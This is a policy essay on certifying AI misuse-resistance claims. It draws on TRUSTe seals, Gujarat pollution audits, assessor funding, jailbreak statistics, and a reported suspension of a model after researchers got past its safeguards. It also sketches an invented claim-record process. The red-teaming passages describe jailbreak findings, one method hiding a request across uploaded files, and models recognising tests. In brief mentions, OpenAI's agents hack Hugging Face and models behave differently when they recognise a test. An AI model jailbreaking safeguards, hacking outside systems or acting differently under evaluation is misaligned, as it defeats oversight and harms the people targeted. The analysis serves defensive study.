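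In September 2009, before GAO published its findings, the agencies had agreed to strengthen testing. GAO's *Energy Star* (2011) reports that EPA introduced third-party certification on 1 January 2011 and that both agencies expanded their testing of products already on the market. By May, EPA had received about 10,000 new submissions. Some manufacturers complained about the cost and considered participating less, so stricter certification may have driven away some good products as well as bad ones.

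### TRUSTe and adverse selection

TRUSTe was a third-party certifier, but websites with its seal were less likely to be trustworthy than those without it. It sold privacy seals that websites displayed on pages where visitors registered or paid. *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) took about half a million of the most popular sites and checked TRUSTe's members against ratings by SiteAdvisor, a company that tested websites automatically. SiteAdvisor entered a new email address in each form it found and counted the messages that followed. It also installed downloads on virtual computers and scanned them for spyware.

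| | Trustworthy | Untrustworthy | Share untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified by TRUSTe | 874 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Not certified by TRUSTe | 515,309 | 13,148 | 2.5% |

TRUSTe had certified 0.17% of the trustworthy sites and 0.38% of the untrustworthy ones, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 0.45. Seeing the seal should have lowered a visitor's confidence that a site was trustworthy from 97.5% to 94.6%. The difference remained when Edelman controlled for a site's popularity and type, and when he looked only at sites with downloads or email forms, which had more ways to fail SiteAdvisor's tests.

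Edelman's explanation is adverse selection, in which one side of a deal knows something the other can't see, and the deal attracts too many people whose hidden qualities make them a bad risk. For example, people who expect to live long buy more annuities, which costs the insurer money. Similarly, a website's owner knows whether it sends spam, but a visitor doesn't. If a spammer and a famous shop can both get a privacy seal easily, the spammer has more reason to apply, because it could gain many new registrations while the shop may gain little.

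TRUSTe did little to keep such sites out. It relied mainly on applicants' self-assessments, charged up to $7,999 a year for a seal and earned nothing by refusing one. It had reportedly revoked two certificates in ten years. TRUSTe concluded that none of the 3,416 complaints it had received since January 2003 required a member to change anything.

The seal seems to have become less reliable over time. None of TRUSTe's 28 members in January 1998 was untrustworthy, compared with 3.4% of its 1,554 members in January 2006. Edelman suggests that reputable early members gave the seal a good reputation, and that less reputable sites could profit from that reputation until visitors noticed. He had to judge the early members by their later behaviour, so this trend is less certain than the main comparison. An AI certificate could become less reliable in the same way if leading developers earned it under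 a strict assessor and weaker developers later bought it from a lenient one.

Edelman first published the study in 2006. Virus Bulletin's *Web trust symbol can't be trusted* (2006) reported that TRUSTe considered his methodology false. In its reply, TRUSTe called SiteAdvisor a potentially useful monitoring tool but not an authority on privacy, and said its own programme would err on the side of rating companies trustworthy. TRUSTe's *We Don’t Do SiteAdvisor* (2006) repeated that the two organisations looked at different things. TRUSTe also said two of the four sites Edelman had criticised by name had left the programme, and that it had listed a third by mistake.

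Edelman disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. He answered in *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness* that one of the two departed sites had held its seal for more than 13 months and the other for at least eight.

TRUSTe was right that the two organisations measured different things. Its privacy rules did not limit how many emails a site could send, so a site could follow every rule and still fail SiteAdvisor's test. The ratio of 0.45 therefore applies to the claim "this site is safe to use", rather than "this site follows TRUSTe's rules". But many visitors probably thought the seal meant the site was safe. A buyer would make a similar mistake by treating an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate as evidence that a model resists misuse.

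A competing seal from BBBOnLine did better. Only three of its 287 certified sites in the sample were untrustworthy, a likelihood ratio of about 2.4, although with so few cases the advantage could be due to chance. BBBOnLine had about three dozen rules and admitted only members of a local Better Business Bureau with a satisfactory record of handling complaints. These checks helped create a backlog. BBBOnLine had issued only 631 certificates, and it later closed the programme to new applicants. Similarly, few AI developers may be willing to wait if each audit takes months.

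### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

An auditor who visits in person may still report what the client wants. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories with high pollution potential must hire private auditors to measure their emissions three times a year and report to the state regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment, run with the regulator, on 473 plants. About half of the plants, chosen at random, stayed under the ordinary system, and the experiment changed four things for the rest.

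| | Ordinary system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | The plant chose | The researchers assigned one at random |
| Payment | The plant paid, on average about 24,000 rupees | A central pool paid a fixed 45,000 rupees, about $900 |
| Checks | Very little oversight | Engineering colleges repeated 20% of readings, unannounced |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, 35,000 to 52,500 rupees depending on accuracy |

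The ordinary system already had formal safeguards. An audit firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports. But the average audit cost less than taking and analysing all the samples would have, so some auditors were probably inventing readings.

To check the auditors' reports, the researchers had engineers measure the same pollutants at the same places soon after the auditors visited. Under the ordinary system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for suspended particles, while the engineers found that 59% did. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit.

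The reforms reduced these false reports by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more violations under the reformed one. The improvement therefore came from changing the auditors' incentives, not from choosing better auditors.

The published figures give a rough estimate of the likelihood ratio, assuming auditors never reported a compliant reading as a violation. Under the ordinary system, auditors passed about 65% of the readings that broke the limit, which gives a ratio of about 1.5. Under the reformed system they passed about 14%, which gives a ratio of about 7. A report of compliance was correct about 66% of the time under the ordinary system and 92% under the reformed one.

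Pollution also fell. About six months after the last audits, it averaged 0.21 standard deviations lower at the reformed plants than at the others (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the effect on air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The dirtiest plants made nearly all the improvement, and the share of readings within the limits hardly changed. The regulator seldom closed plants or cut off their power unless they were far above a limit, so plants slightly above one had little to fear from an honest report.

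No experiment has separated the effects of the four changes. The researchers introduced three of them together, and had too few plants to test each one alone. The best evidence is about the bonus. When it began, auditors' pollution readings at the reformed plants rose by about 0.26 standard deviations, after declining during the first year. The repeat measurements also seem to have helped, because auditors in the ordinary group became more accurate after engineers rechecked one of their plants. Neither comparison was randomised.

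Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on each other. Without repeat measurements, a plant could bribe even a well-paid auditor. As long as plants choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency brings an auditor more business, even if someone occasionally checks the results. The researchers tentatively estimate that the reforms cost $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth $7,300, but stress that these figures rest on strong assumptions.

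### Who pays AI assessors

A developer that pays a commercial evaluator can hire a different one next time if it dislikes the result. This is the most obvious conflict of interest, and METR has avoided it by running on donations. It took no payment from OpenAI for its report on the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, also started with philanthropic money.

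Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, warn that many assessors are small enough to become dependent on a single developer. Their staff may also own shares in an AI company that used to employ them, or hope to work for one later. Donations avoid some of these problems, but Koivula and Tlaie consider them too unpredictable and small to fund as many assessments as governments and the public want.

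An assessor that takes no money from a developer can still depend on it for access and permission to publish. Most evaluators work under confidential contracts, and Anthropic could have vetoed even METR's review of its August risk report.

Assessors also need a developer's staff to answer their questions, and a dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 showed how fragile that cooperation can be. OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face hack, for which OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, examine internal records.

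Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with the outside investigators. In a post reproduced in Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI had told him it was firing him because of how he communicated with METR. He said that OpenAI gave no details and put nothing in writing, and that talking to METR was his job. He believed the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents were thinking. Balesni said OpenAI had told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He denied ever sharing OpenAI's intellectual property. The three researchers feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a reason to stop working with METR.

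OpenAI denied this in a statement quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. The company said a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, and a breach of trust beyond what the researchers had described in their open letter. It said it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. It also said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors and remained committed to embedding them in the company.

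thezvi, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, observes that most outsiders who discussed the case believed the researchers. That is weak evidence, because OpenAI's statement did not describe the breach and outsiders could not examine it. But the effect on assessors may be similar whoever is right. If OpenAI punished people for talking to METR, its remaining staff have good reason to say less. If the three did mishandle information, colleagues who don't know what they did wrong may become just as cautious. Developers could reduce this problem by giving staff written rules on what they may tell an assessor.

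### Credit ratings and pooled funding

In *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, Scholl criticises proposals for licensed verification organisations, such as those California plans to designate. He expects a market in AI assessment to fail as credit ratings did before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks then combined loans into packages and paid rating agencies to grade them. If an agency would not give a package AAA, the highest grade, the bank could take it to a more lenient agency. Agencies lost business immediately if they were strict, and the penalties for leniency came only years later and were never large enough to threaten an agency's survival.

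Studies cited by Duflo and colleagues support this account. Griffin and Tang found that one agency's internal surveillance team judged complex debt more accurately than the team responsible for winning business. Strobl and Xia compared the ratings of an agency paid by the companies it rated with those of an agency paid by investors, and found a wider gap where the first agency seemed to have more business at stake.

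Shopping for an assessor makes a certificate weaker evidence, even if every assessor is honest. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that three certifiers each pass 90% of good models and 20% of bad ones, and that their mistakes are independent. A developer that tries all three and publishes only a favourable result will get at least one certificate for 99.9% of good models and 48.8% of bad ones. The likelihood ratio falls from 4.5 to about 2, so a buyer who was 80% confident that the model was good should become 89% confident instead of 95%. A public register of every assessment a developer begins, including abandoned ones, would help buyers notice when a developer has shopped around.

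Scholl doubts that buyers will demand stricter assessors. The buyer of a building wants strict fire safety because they could be inside during a fire. A company buying an AI model might prefer a cheaper and faster assessment, since much of the harm from misuse would fall on other people.

Koivula and Tlaie want to stop developers from choosing their own assessors. Leading AI companies would contribute to a common fund, perhaps 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI, or about $10 million to $50 million each at the spending levels Koivula and Tlaie cite. An independent non-profit would run the fund, choose the assessors and pay them. Assessors could report interference through a protected channel and would have to stop working with a company after a set period.

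The Gujarat experiment is good evidence for the central idea, because its reforms also used a common pool and stopped plants from choosing their auditors. It offers less support for rotation. Before the reforms, Gujarat already limited how long an auditor could work for a plant, but auditors still filed false reports because the next plant would also choose and pay its own auditor. A company that disliked the results could also stop contributing to a voluntary fund.

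Scholl objects that random assignment removes the competition that is supposed to make assessors improve. If assessors receive the same work and pay whatever they do, they have little reason to develop better tests. The bonus in Gujarat suggests that assessors could instead compete on accuracy, with money or future assignments going to those whose findings hold up best. They would then compete to satisfy the fund instead of the developer.

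Assigning auditors would be harder for AI than for factories. More than 30 audit firms took part in each year of the Gujarat experiment, and a visit lasted about a day. METR's study of AI research at Anthropic took eleven weeks, and few organisations could have carried it out. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where it takes time to learn how a client works, which would probably suit AI developers.

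### Risks without an agreed measure

Engineers could check the auditors in Gujarat because both groups measured the same pollutant at the same outlet with the same technology. A large difference between their readings was a reason to doubt the auditor's. But a second team that repeated Alder's 500 attacks could get a different success rate even if both teams were careful and honest. A bonus for agreeing with the second team could even make the testing worse by encouraging everyone to use the same familiar attacks.

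Other claims can't be rechecked in this way. Anthropic rates the risk from misalignment as "low", for example, but nobody can measure the true risk. A catastrophe would be strong evidence against the rating, but a year without one would prove little, because even a dangerously high risk might not cause a catastrophe that year. Nobody can estimate P(L | not T) without a way to find out which certified claims were false, so any likelihood ratio for the certificate would be a guess. There are also only a few frontier developers, while Edelman could compare hundreds of thousands of websites.

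GAO's method is easier to adapt. A regulator could give assessors a mixture of sound models and models with deliberate faults, such as a disabled filter or a hidden behaviour added in training, and count how many of each they passed. If an assessor passed 18 of 20 sound models and 2 of 20 faulty ones, the estimated ratio of the two pass rates would be 9. With only 20 faulty models, however, the 95% confidence interval for the false-pass rate would run from about 1% to 32%. The result would also apply only to the kinds of fault the regulator knew how to create, and faults that arise by accident in a frontier model may be harder to find.

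## Why claims about misuse become false after release

Even a perfect assessor could judge only the model, safeguards and attacks that existed on the day of the test. A claim that a model resists misuse may be true that day and become false later because one of these changes. It may also have been false all along because the model had a weakness that nobody had found.

Suppose Alder claims in March that no simple trick gets past the safeguards on Alder 3.1. If Alder turns off the input filter for a large customer in May and simple tricks start to work, the claim becomes false in May. If Alder leaves the filter on, but a student discovers a simple trick in June that would also have worked in March, the claim was false when Alder published it. Alder's dated test result stays true in both cases, though it may no longer be a good guide to what attackers can do.

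Alder could have avoided the problem in May by testing again before it turned the filter off. To find the other weakness before the student did, it would have needed people to keep attacking an unchanged model, because nothing would have prompted a new test. The difference could also matter in court, since the good-faith exemptions in the California and Illinois laws would probably protect a developer that missed an obscure weakness better than one that turned off a filter and left the old claim on its website.

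### Six causes

The last column of the table uses the parts of Alder's detailed claim, such as the model version, the safeguards and the type of attacker.

| Cause | Changed or never true? | Can the developer see it happen? | Part of the claim it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model version | Changed | Yes | Model version |
| Altered safeguards | Changed | Usually, but it can overlook a wrong setting | Safeguards |
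| New tools or wider access | Changed | Yes for its own tools and customers, only partly for software that customers build | Limits, sometimes safeguards |
| Users fine-tuning open weights | Changed | Rarely | Model version and safeguards |
| More skilled or persistent attackers | Depends on the wording | Sometimes, through monitoring | Type of attacker, time allowed in the test |
| Tests that differed from real use | Never true | Only by comparing the tests with real use | Test |

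A new version of a model can be easier to misuse than the last one, as OpenAI found with GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol in November 2026. In the system card, quoted by thezvi, OpenAI reports "regressions in jailbreak resistance" and says that it adjusted which high-risk requests both models refuse. OpenAI also tightened access to the more permissive configurations of Astra, and at launch it planned to offer reduced cybersecurity refusals only to a smaller group, approved separately under a programme called Daybreak Red. It may have had other reasons for that restriction, such as Astra's skill at cyberattacks.

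Mowshowitz considers the regressions only partly mitigated. A stricter boundary makes a model refuse more requests, but it may do little against an effective jailbreak, which works by getting past refusals. A buyer who relied on test results for GPT-6 Astra could easily have overestimated how well its successor resisted misuse.

A new version can also be more dangerous without being easier to jailbreak, because a successful attacker gains access to a more capable model. Anthropic cited Claude Fable 5.1's increased cyber capabilities when it set that model's filters to block a wider range of borderline requests.

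**Altered safeguards.** A developer normally alters a model's safeguards itself, but it can overlook a change, as Anthropic did with the eleven-month gap in its biological weapons filters. Safeguards can also depend on another product. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5, the model usually passes a flagged cybersecurity request to "the most recent Opus model", which at launch was Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic concluded that Fable 5 gives attackers no more help than Opus 4.8. If Anthropic later sent those requests to a more capable Opus model, this conclusion could become false even though Fable 5 had not changed.

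Developers also have a commercial reason to loosen filters. Anthropic admitted in its launch post, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), that its filters would sometimes block harmless requests, and said it hoped to narrow them as soon as possible. It would need to repeat its tests after each change to know whether the old results still held.

**New tools and wider access.** A model that can run software for hours can do more harm than one that only answers questions. SC Media's *‘Mythos-level’ Fable model released to public* describes a test in which the company Trajectory Labs built a custom harness (software that runs a model and connects it to tools) and, after five days, got Opus 4.8 to exploit a flaw in the Firefox browser. An early version of Fable 5's safeguards was protecting the model. A developer may see the requests a harness sends, but not everything the harness does with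 the answers.

Access can widen without any change to the model. Claude Mythos 5 is the same underlying model as Fable 5 with fewer safeguards. Anthropic offers it to selected organisations, mainly those that protect important software under a programme called Project Glasswing. Each new organisation gives attackers more accounts to try to steal, and tests of Fable 5 do not measure that risk.

**Fine-tuned open weights.** Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can fine-tune it (train it further on a smaller set of examples) to stop refusing, and can run it without the developer's filters. Chae and colleagues point out that developers often have no practical way to monitor, detect or remedy what users do with these models. Licences help little, because 61.4% of the 500 models the researchers studied had permissive open-source licences, which place almost no restrictions on use. A developer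 should therefore limit its claim to the unmodified model, or test how the model behaves after someone has deliberately trained its safeguards away.

Claims about misuse can become false as attackers improve their methods. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested the launch version of Fable 5. SC Media reports that within a few hours UK AISI had found a jailbreak for single questions about finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. After about two days, it had extended the method to harmful tasks with several steps, though it did not complete a long attack. A test that lasted only a few hours would have missed this more serious result. UK AISI called its results interim and warned against using these times to compare Fable 5 with other models.

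A new jailbreak can make a claim about misuse false or show that it was never true, depending on how the claim is worded. "Nobody can bypass our safeguards" was false from the start, while "fewer than 1% of attacks succeed" may have been true until the method spread. Anthropic keeps traffic on Fable 5 for 30 days, partly to study new jailbreaks and detect attacks spread over many requests. But a filter may not flag a jailbreak that gets past it, so the developer may have to wait for someone else to find it.

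Anthropic attacked Fable 5 with automated systems that could work for 400 turns and go back to an earlier point when blocked. The systems succeeded in 5.4% of attempts, compared with 56.6% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic cautioned that most of the tasks were simple and unlike real cyberattacks, and said it had not yet seen a jailbreak succeed on more realistic tasks in its production system. The results are therefore good evidence that Fable 5 resisted this kind of attack better than Opus 4.8, but much weaker evidence of how often a criminal would succeed.

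The model may also behave differently in tests than after release. OpenAI reported more signs of test recognition in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. If a model refuses harmful requests more often when it recognises a test, the developer will overestimate its resistance to misuse.

### What a clean test proves

Suppose that testers make n attempts to jailbreak a model and all of them fail. If each attempt has the same independent probability p of success, the probability of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the success rate is the value of p that makes this probability 5%:

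(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small values of p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

If 0.3% of attempts succeed, testers would still see a thousand straight failures about one time in 20. A thousand failures are therefore consistent with a success rate of 0.3%, or about 3,000 successes in a million similar attempts, and higher rates are still possible.

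Anthropic ran two bug bounties, programmes that invite outsiders to look for flaws, and SC Media gives the number of attempts in each. The private one received 2,000 submissions and no jailbreaks, so the upper bound on the success rate is 0.15%. The public one involved about 100,000 attempts and produced no universal jailbreak, one that lets a user work with the model as if it had no safeguards. The upper bound for universal jailbreaks is therefore 0.003%. Participants also found two jailbreaks that worked only on specific, simpler tasks.

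The second bound is much weaker if the attempts were not independent. SC Media reports an estimated 1,000 hours of total effort, or one attempt every 36 seconds, so many attempts were probably automated or slight variations on each other. If the 100,000 attempts represented only 300 different ideas, the upper bound on the chance that a new idea would work is 3/300, or 1%.

Real attackers also learn from their failures, so their hundredth attempt may have a better chance than their first. They also share what works. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one attempt in 1,000 produces a working jailbreak. If everyone kept their jailbreaks secret and used them only once, a million attempts would give about 1,000 successes. But if the first person to succeed, after about 1,000 attempts, published a method that worked 90% of the time, the remaining 999,000 attempts would give about 899,000 successes.

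The developer can limit the damage by acting quickly. If it blocks the published method after another 10,000 attempts, attackers will have used it successfully about 9,000 times instead of 899,000. A clean test before release cannot show how quickly the developer will block a published method.

The bound can also be too pessimistic. Anthropic's automated attackers could retry after being blocked, but a real user who repeatedly triggers the filters may lose their account long before the thousandth attempt. Professional testers may also be better at jailbreaking than most criminals. A developer can make a clean result more informative by reporting the number of attempts, how many different methods the testers tried, and how long they worked.

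### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, describing it as a model the company had "made safe for general use". In the launch post, Anthropic said that the public bug bounty had found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours of testing. It also said that an outside partner had tried single harmful requests, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and that Fable 5 had complied with none of these requests.

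These claims came with qualifications. Anthropic disclosed that UK AISI had made progress towards a universal jailbreak, and said that preventing all such jailbreaks was probably impossible. It judged in the system card that breaking its cybersecurity safeguards was "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". The card also reports that the safeguards flagged 407 of 410 runs of ExploitBench, a test of exploiting flaws in the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser. On average, they flagged a run after 27 turns.

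Researchers at Amazon then found a way past the safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. The US government learned of their report.

On 12 June, Anthropic received a government order to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. The order used export controls, which restrict the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality immediately, so it disabled both models for everyone.

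The government and Anthropic disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026), a CNN report, cites the government's claim that the method gave Fable 5 the capabilities of Mythos. The Executive Brief's *In 24 hours, White House exports controls hit Anthropic’s Fable 5*, which retells other press reports, adds that officials checked Amazon's findings with the National Security Agency and felt they had "proof". Unnamed officials cited in the article said they had asked Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily before issuing the order. Anthropic's public statements do not mention this request, and the officials' account remains unconfirmed.

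Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, described a "narrow potential jailbreak" that had revealed a few minor vulnerabilities, all already known. The company said the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern and that officials had provided only verbal evidence. Anthropic complied but objected that applying the same standard to every company would essentially halt the release of new frontier models.

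Anthropic gave a fuller account on 30 June in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). It explained that it had deliberately set its filters to block many requests that were probably harmless, so someone can get past a filter and still reach only low-risk help. Anthropic put Amazon's method in this category. A more serious jailbreak would unlock a particular harmful behaviour, and a universal one would unlock a whole class of them.

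Anthropic supported this view by giving the same problems to other models. Several less capable ones, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could also write the exploit code, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5.

This is good evidence that the help Amazon obtained added little to what attackers already had, but weaker evidence about what else the method could unlock. Seeing Fable 5 solve a problem that Haiku 4.5 can also solve does not show whether the method gives access to Fable 5's greater skills. Anthropic says that the method exposed no capabilities unique to Mythos, but does not report trying it on problems that only a Mythos-level model could solve. Its first statement mentioned only the discovery of vulnerabilities, while the later one added the exploit code. The public statements are not detailed enough for outsiders to settle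 the disagreement.

### The terms of return

On 26 June, the government allowed a set of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June, and Anthropic started restoring Fable 5 to users worldwide the next day. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* counts 18 days from the order to its withdrawal. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* notes that Mythos 5 remained limited to the approved US organisations.

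Before Fable 5 returned, Anthropic trained a new filter that it says blocks Amazon's method in more than 99% of cases. The filter also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. According to Anthropic, researchers at the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". Safeguards that are strong overall can still have one serious gap.

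Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick set out the conditions in a letter to Anthropic. Frenkel and Swanson, in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic’s most powerful AI models*, report that the company agreed to:

- look for security risks in the models and address them
- work with the government on protocols and standards for these and future models
- tell the government about any malicious activity.

Lutnick reserved the right to reconsider if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed. Anthropic also promised to give the government early access to some future models and their safeguards, notify it quickly of significant jailbreaks, and provide staff and computing power for joint research.

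None of the reported conditions specifies how serious a jailbreak must be to justify another suspension. Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, written by a former White House staffer during the suspension, argued that even the administration did not seem to know what standard a powerful model had to meet. Anthropic and the government could therefore have the same dispute over the next jailbreak.

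Anthropic has started drafting a common severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other companies. It would score a jailbreak on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it takes to use and how easily other people could obtain it. The last criterion matters because, as with the published method, a jailbreak does far more damage once many people know it.

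Anthropic later adopted similar language. For Fable 5, it had said nobody had found a universal jailbreak. For Fable 5.1, it said it had found no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak. Under the draft criteria, a universal jailbreak that was very hard to find and use might not count as critical, so the new claim could remain true after someone found one. Readers need the definition of "critical" to know which jailbreaks the claim covers.

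### Whether a different tier would have caught the problem

Anthropic has reported no change to Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards between the release and the order, so Amazon's method would presumably have worked on the first day. The claim "safe for general use" was therefore false from the start if the method was as serious as the government believed, but at least defensible if Anthropic was right about its severity. The narrower claim that nobody had found a universal jailbreak was unaffected, because even the government, in Gold's account, did not say that Amazon had found one.

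Detailed disclosure came closest to giving an early warning. A reader of the system card could have learned on 9 June that UK AISI had needed only a few hours to build a jailbreak for questions about vulnerabilities, the same general subject as Amazon's finding. SC Media reported this before the government acted. Nobody could have predicted Amazon's particular method from the card, but a careful reader would have expected someone to find something like it.

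The launch post was less informative because Anthropic mentioned UK AISI's progress but left out how quickly the first jailbreak was found. A reader who saw only that the model was safe for general use would have had no warning that it could be jailbroken.

A certifier would probably not have found the method either. Anthropic says the US government, UK AISI, private organisations and its own staff had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards before release, so one more assessor working for a few weeks might well have missed the same weakness. Anthropic could have improved its chances by asking more of its Glasswing partners to attack Fable 5 before the public launch, since Amazon is one of them and evidently had researchers who could do it.

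Hyperdimensional argues that developers can learn to make good safeguards only from large-scale use by real people. The speed of Amazon's discovery partly supports this, but the public bears the risk if a criminal makes the first serious discovery. A gradual release would give the developer some of the same experience while fewer people could misuse the model.

A certificate could still have made the dispute easier to resolve. If the certification standard had defined an unacceptable jailbreak in advance, for instance as one that gives an attacker help no public model can provide, CAISI could have tested Amazon's method against that definition. The government would then have had a stated reason to suspend Fable 5 or to leave it available while Anthropic repaired the filter.

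## How to update, suspend and withdraw a claim

When a developer learns of a new jailbreak, it usually repairs its safeguards first. Its claims about those safeguards remain in the launch post, the system card, the certifier's register and customers' purchasing files. Someone has to decide whether each claim is still true and tell the people who relied on it. This is much easier if the developer has kept a record of each claim from the day it was published.

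### A record for each claim

Buyers want to know how Alder 3.1 behaves now, as well as how it behaved in the March test. Suppose Alder therefore also claims that fewer than 5% of attempts succeed. The test supports this claim because the upper end of its confidence interval was about 4%. Cedar, an invented certifier whose standard allows up to 5%, has checked the claim and issued a certificate.

| Field | Alder's entry |
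|---|---|
| Exact wording | "Fewer than 5% of attempts by security professionals get Alder 3.1 to give working help with a cyberattack." |
| Model and safeguard versions | Alder 3.1; input filter 8; account monitoring 4 |
| Conditions of use | English; prompts and uploaded files; one account per attacker; no customised versions |
| Evidence and its date | 12 successes in 500 attempts, 2 to 13 March 2026 |
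| Checked by | Alder's security team; Cedar, 27 March 2026 |
| Where it appears | Launch post, system card, Cedar's register |
| Expiry date | 13 September 2026 |
| Review triggers | New model version; change to the filter or monitoring; new tool; report of an attack that works repeatedly |
| Status | Valid |

A review trigger is an event, named in advance, that requires the developer or certifier to re-examine the claim. During the re-examination, the claim is marked "under review", and buyers should not rely on it. Afterwards the claim may become valid again, or Alder may narrow it to fewer conditions or withdraw it. The claim also has an expiry date in case a change goes unnoticed.

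Brundage and colleagues want audit conclusions to state their assumptions and to lapse automatically when a key assumption fails, because a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. This works well for facts that software can check. If Alder's systems had compared the running filter with the record, the claim would have lapsed for the large customer as soon as someone turned off that customer's filter in May. But a person still has to judge whether a new jailbreak is serious.

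OpenAI already keeps part of such a record. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its legal duties in California and the EU, commits it to documenting why it accepts a model's risks and which foreseeable conditions could undermine that reasoning. Customers would benefit from seeing those conditions next to the claim.

The record should also identify the version of any standard or threshold that the claim mentions. Anthropic revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons on 26 May 2026. According to The Next Web, the old threshold covered AI that could "significantly help" people who want such weapons, while the new one covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. In August, Anthropic said that its models might give significant help but did not meet the new threshold. The same model could therefore cross the old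 threshold but not the new one. Anthropic dates each version of its policy and published a marked-up comparison with this one, so a careful reader can find the change, but someone who reads only that a model "has not crossed the threshold" can't tell which version was applied.

Companies that build products on Alder 3.1 need the record too. Lee and colleagues point out that such companies often depend on models that developers update without notice. They propose a registry of verified safety cases in which oversight bodies could trace changes between versions. If the registry also sent out alerts, a hospital using Alder 3.1 could learn of a change in status on the day Alder made it.

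### One claim from report to reissue

On 6 July, a student tells Alder about a method that hides a harmful request across several uploaded files. An employee records the time, the method and the affected version. Alder also preserves the activity logs and a list of the tools the model could use, because investigators may need both to work out what happened.

Alder then triages the report, which means deciding how serious and urgent it is. Staff try the method 20 times on the released model with the filter on, and it works 9 times, or 45%. The claim's conditions allow uploaded files, so Alder cannot dismiss the result as out of scope.

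Whether the claim is now false depends on how many attackers use the method. If a share *s* of attempts use it and the rest still succeed 2.4% of the time, the overall success rate is

0.45*s* + 0.024(1 − *s*).

This exceeds 5% when *s* is greater than 0.026/0.426, or about 6%. Alder doesn't know the true share, but a method short enough to fit in an email could easily reach that share. On 7 July, Alder marks the claim as under review and notifies Cedar and its customers.

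Alder blocks file uploads for new accounts until it has retrained the filter. Anthropic had a similar plan in 2024. If it could not patch a jailbreak immediately, it would adjust the model's prompting to reinforce the model's safety limits, then retrain its filters and test them against the new jailbreak.

Filter 9 goes live on 15 July. Before Alder can reissue the claim, testers who know the method make 1,000 new attempts, half with file uploads on. The filter blocks the student's files, but a slight variation might still work, and the March result doesn't cover filter 9 because that test used filter 8.

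With uploads off, 14 of 500 attempts succeed (2.8%), and the upper end of the 95% confidence interval is about 4.6%. With uploads on, 41 of 500 succeed (8.2%), with an interval from roughly 6% to 11%. Alder can support its claim only for customers who turn uploads off. If both rates had been too high, it would have had to withdraw the claim completely. The public history now reads:

| Date | Status | Public text |
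|---|---|---|
| 1 April | Valid | "Fewer than 5% of attempts by security professionals get Alder 3.1 to give working help with a cyberattack." |
| 7 July | Under review | "We have credible evidence against this claim. Please do not rely on it. Next update by 24 July." |
| 24 July | Narrowed | "Fewer than 5% of attempts succeed with file uploads off. With uploads on, 41 of 500 succeeded. Customers who have allowed uploads since 1 April may have had less protection than we claimed." |

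The April text stays visible so that a customer who bought the model that month can compare it with the new wording. The last sentence of the July text matters because the method would presumably have worked in April too. Without that sentence, customers might think the weakness first appeared in July and fail to check their older logs.

### Who can change the claim

Alder can correct its own launch post within minutes without asking anyone, but it can also quietly soften the wording, and outsiders may not notice. ConductAtlas, a service that monitors companies' published policies, detected an edit to OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 on 5 September 2026 (*Change record*, 2026). The visible part of the entry mentions only a link in the earlier version, so the edit may have been trivial. But readers should not have to depend on a monitoring service to learn that a system card has changed.

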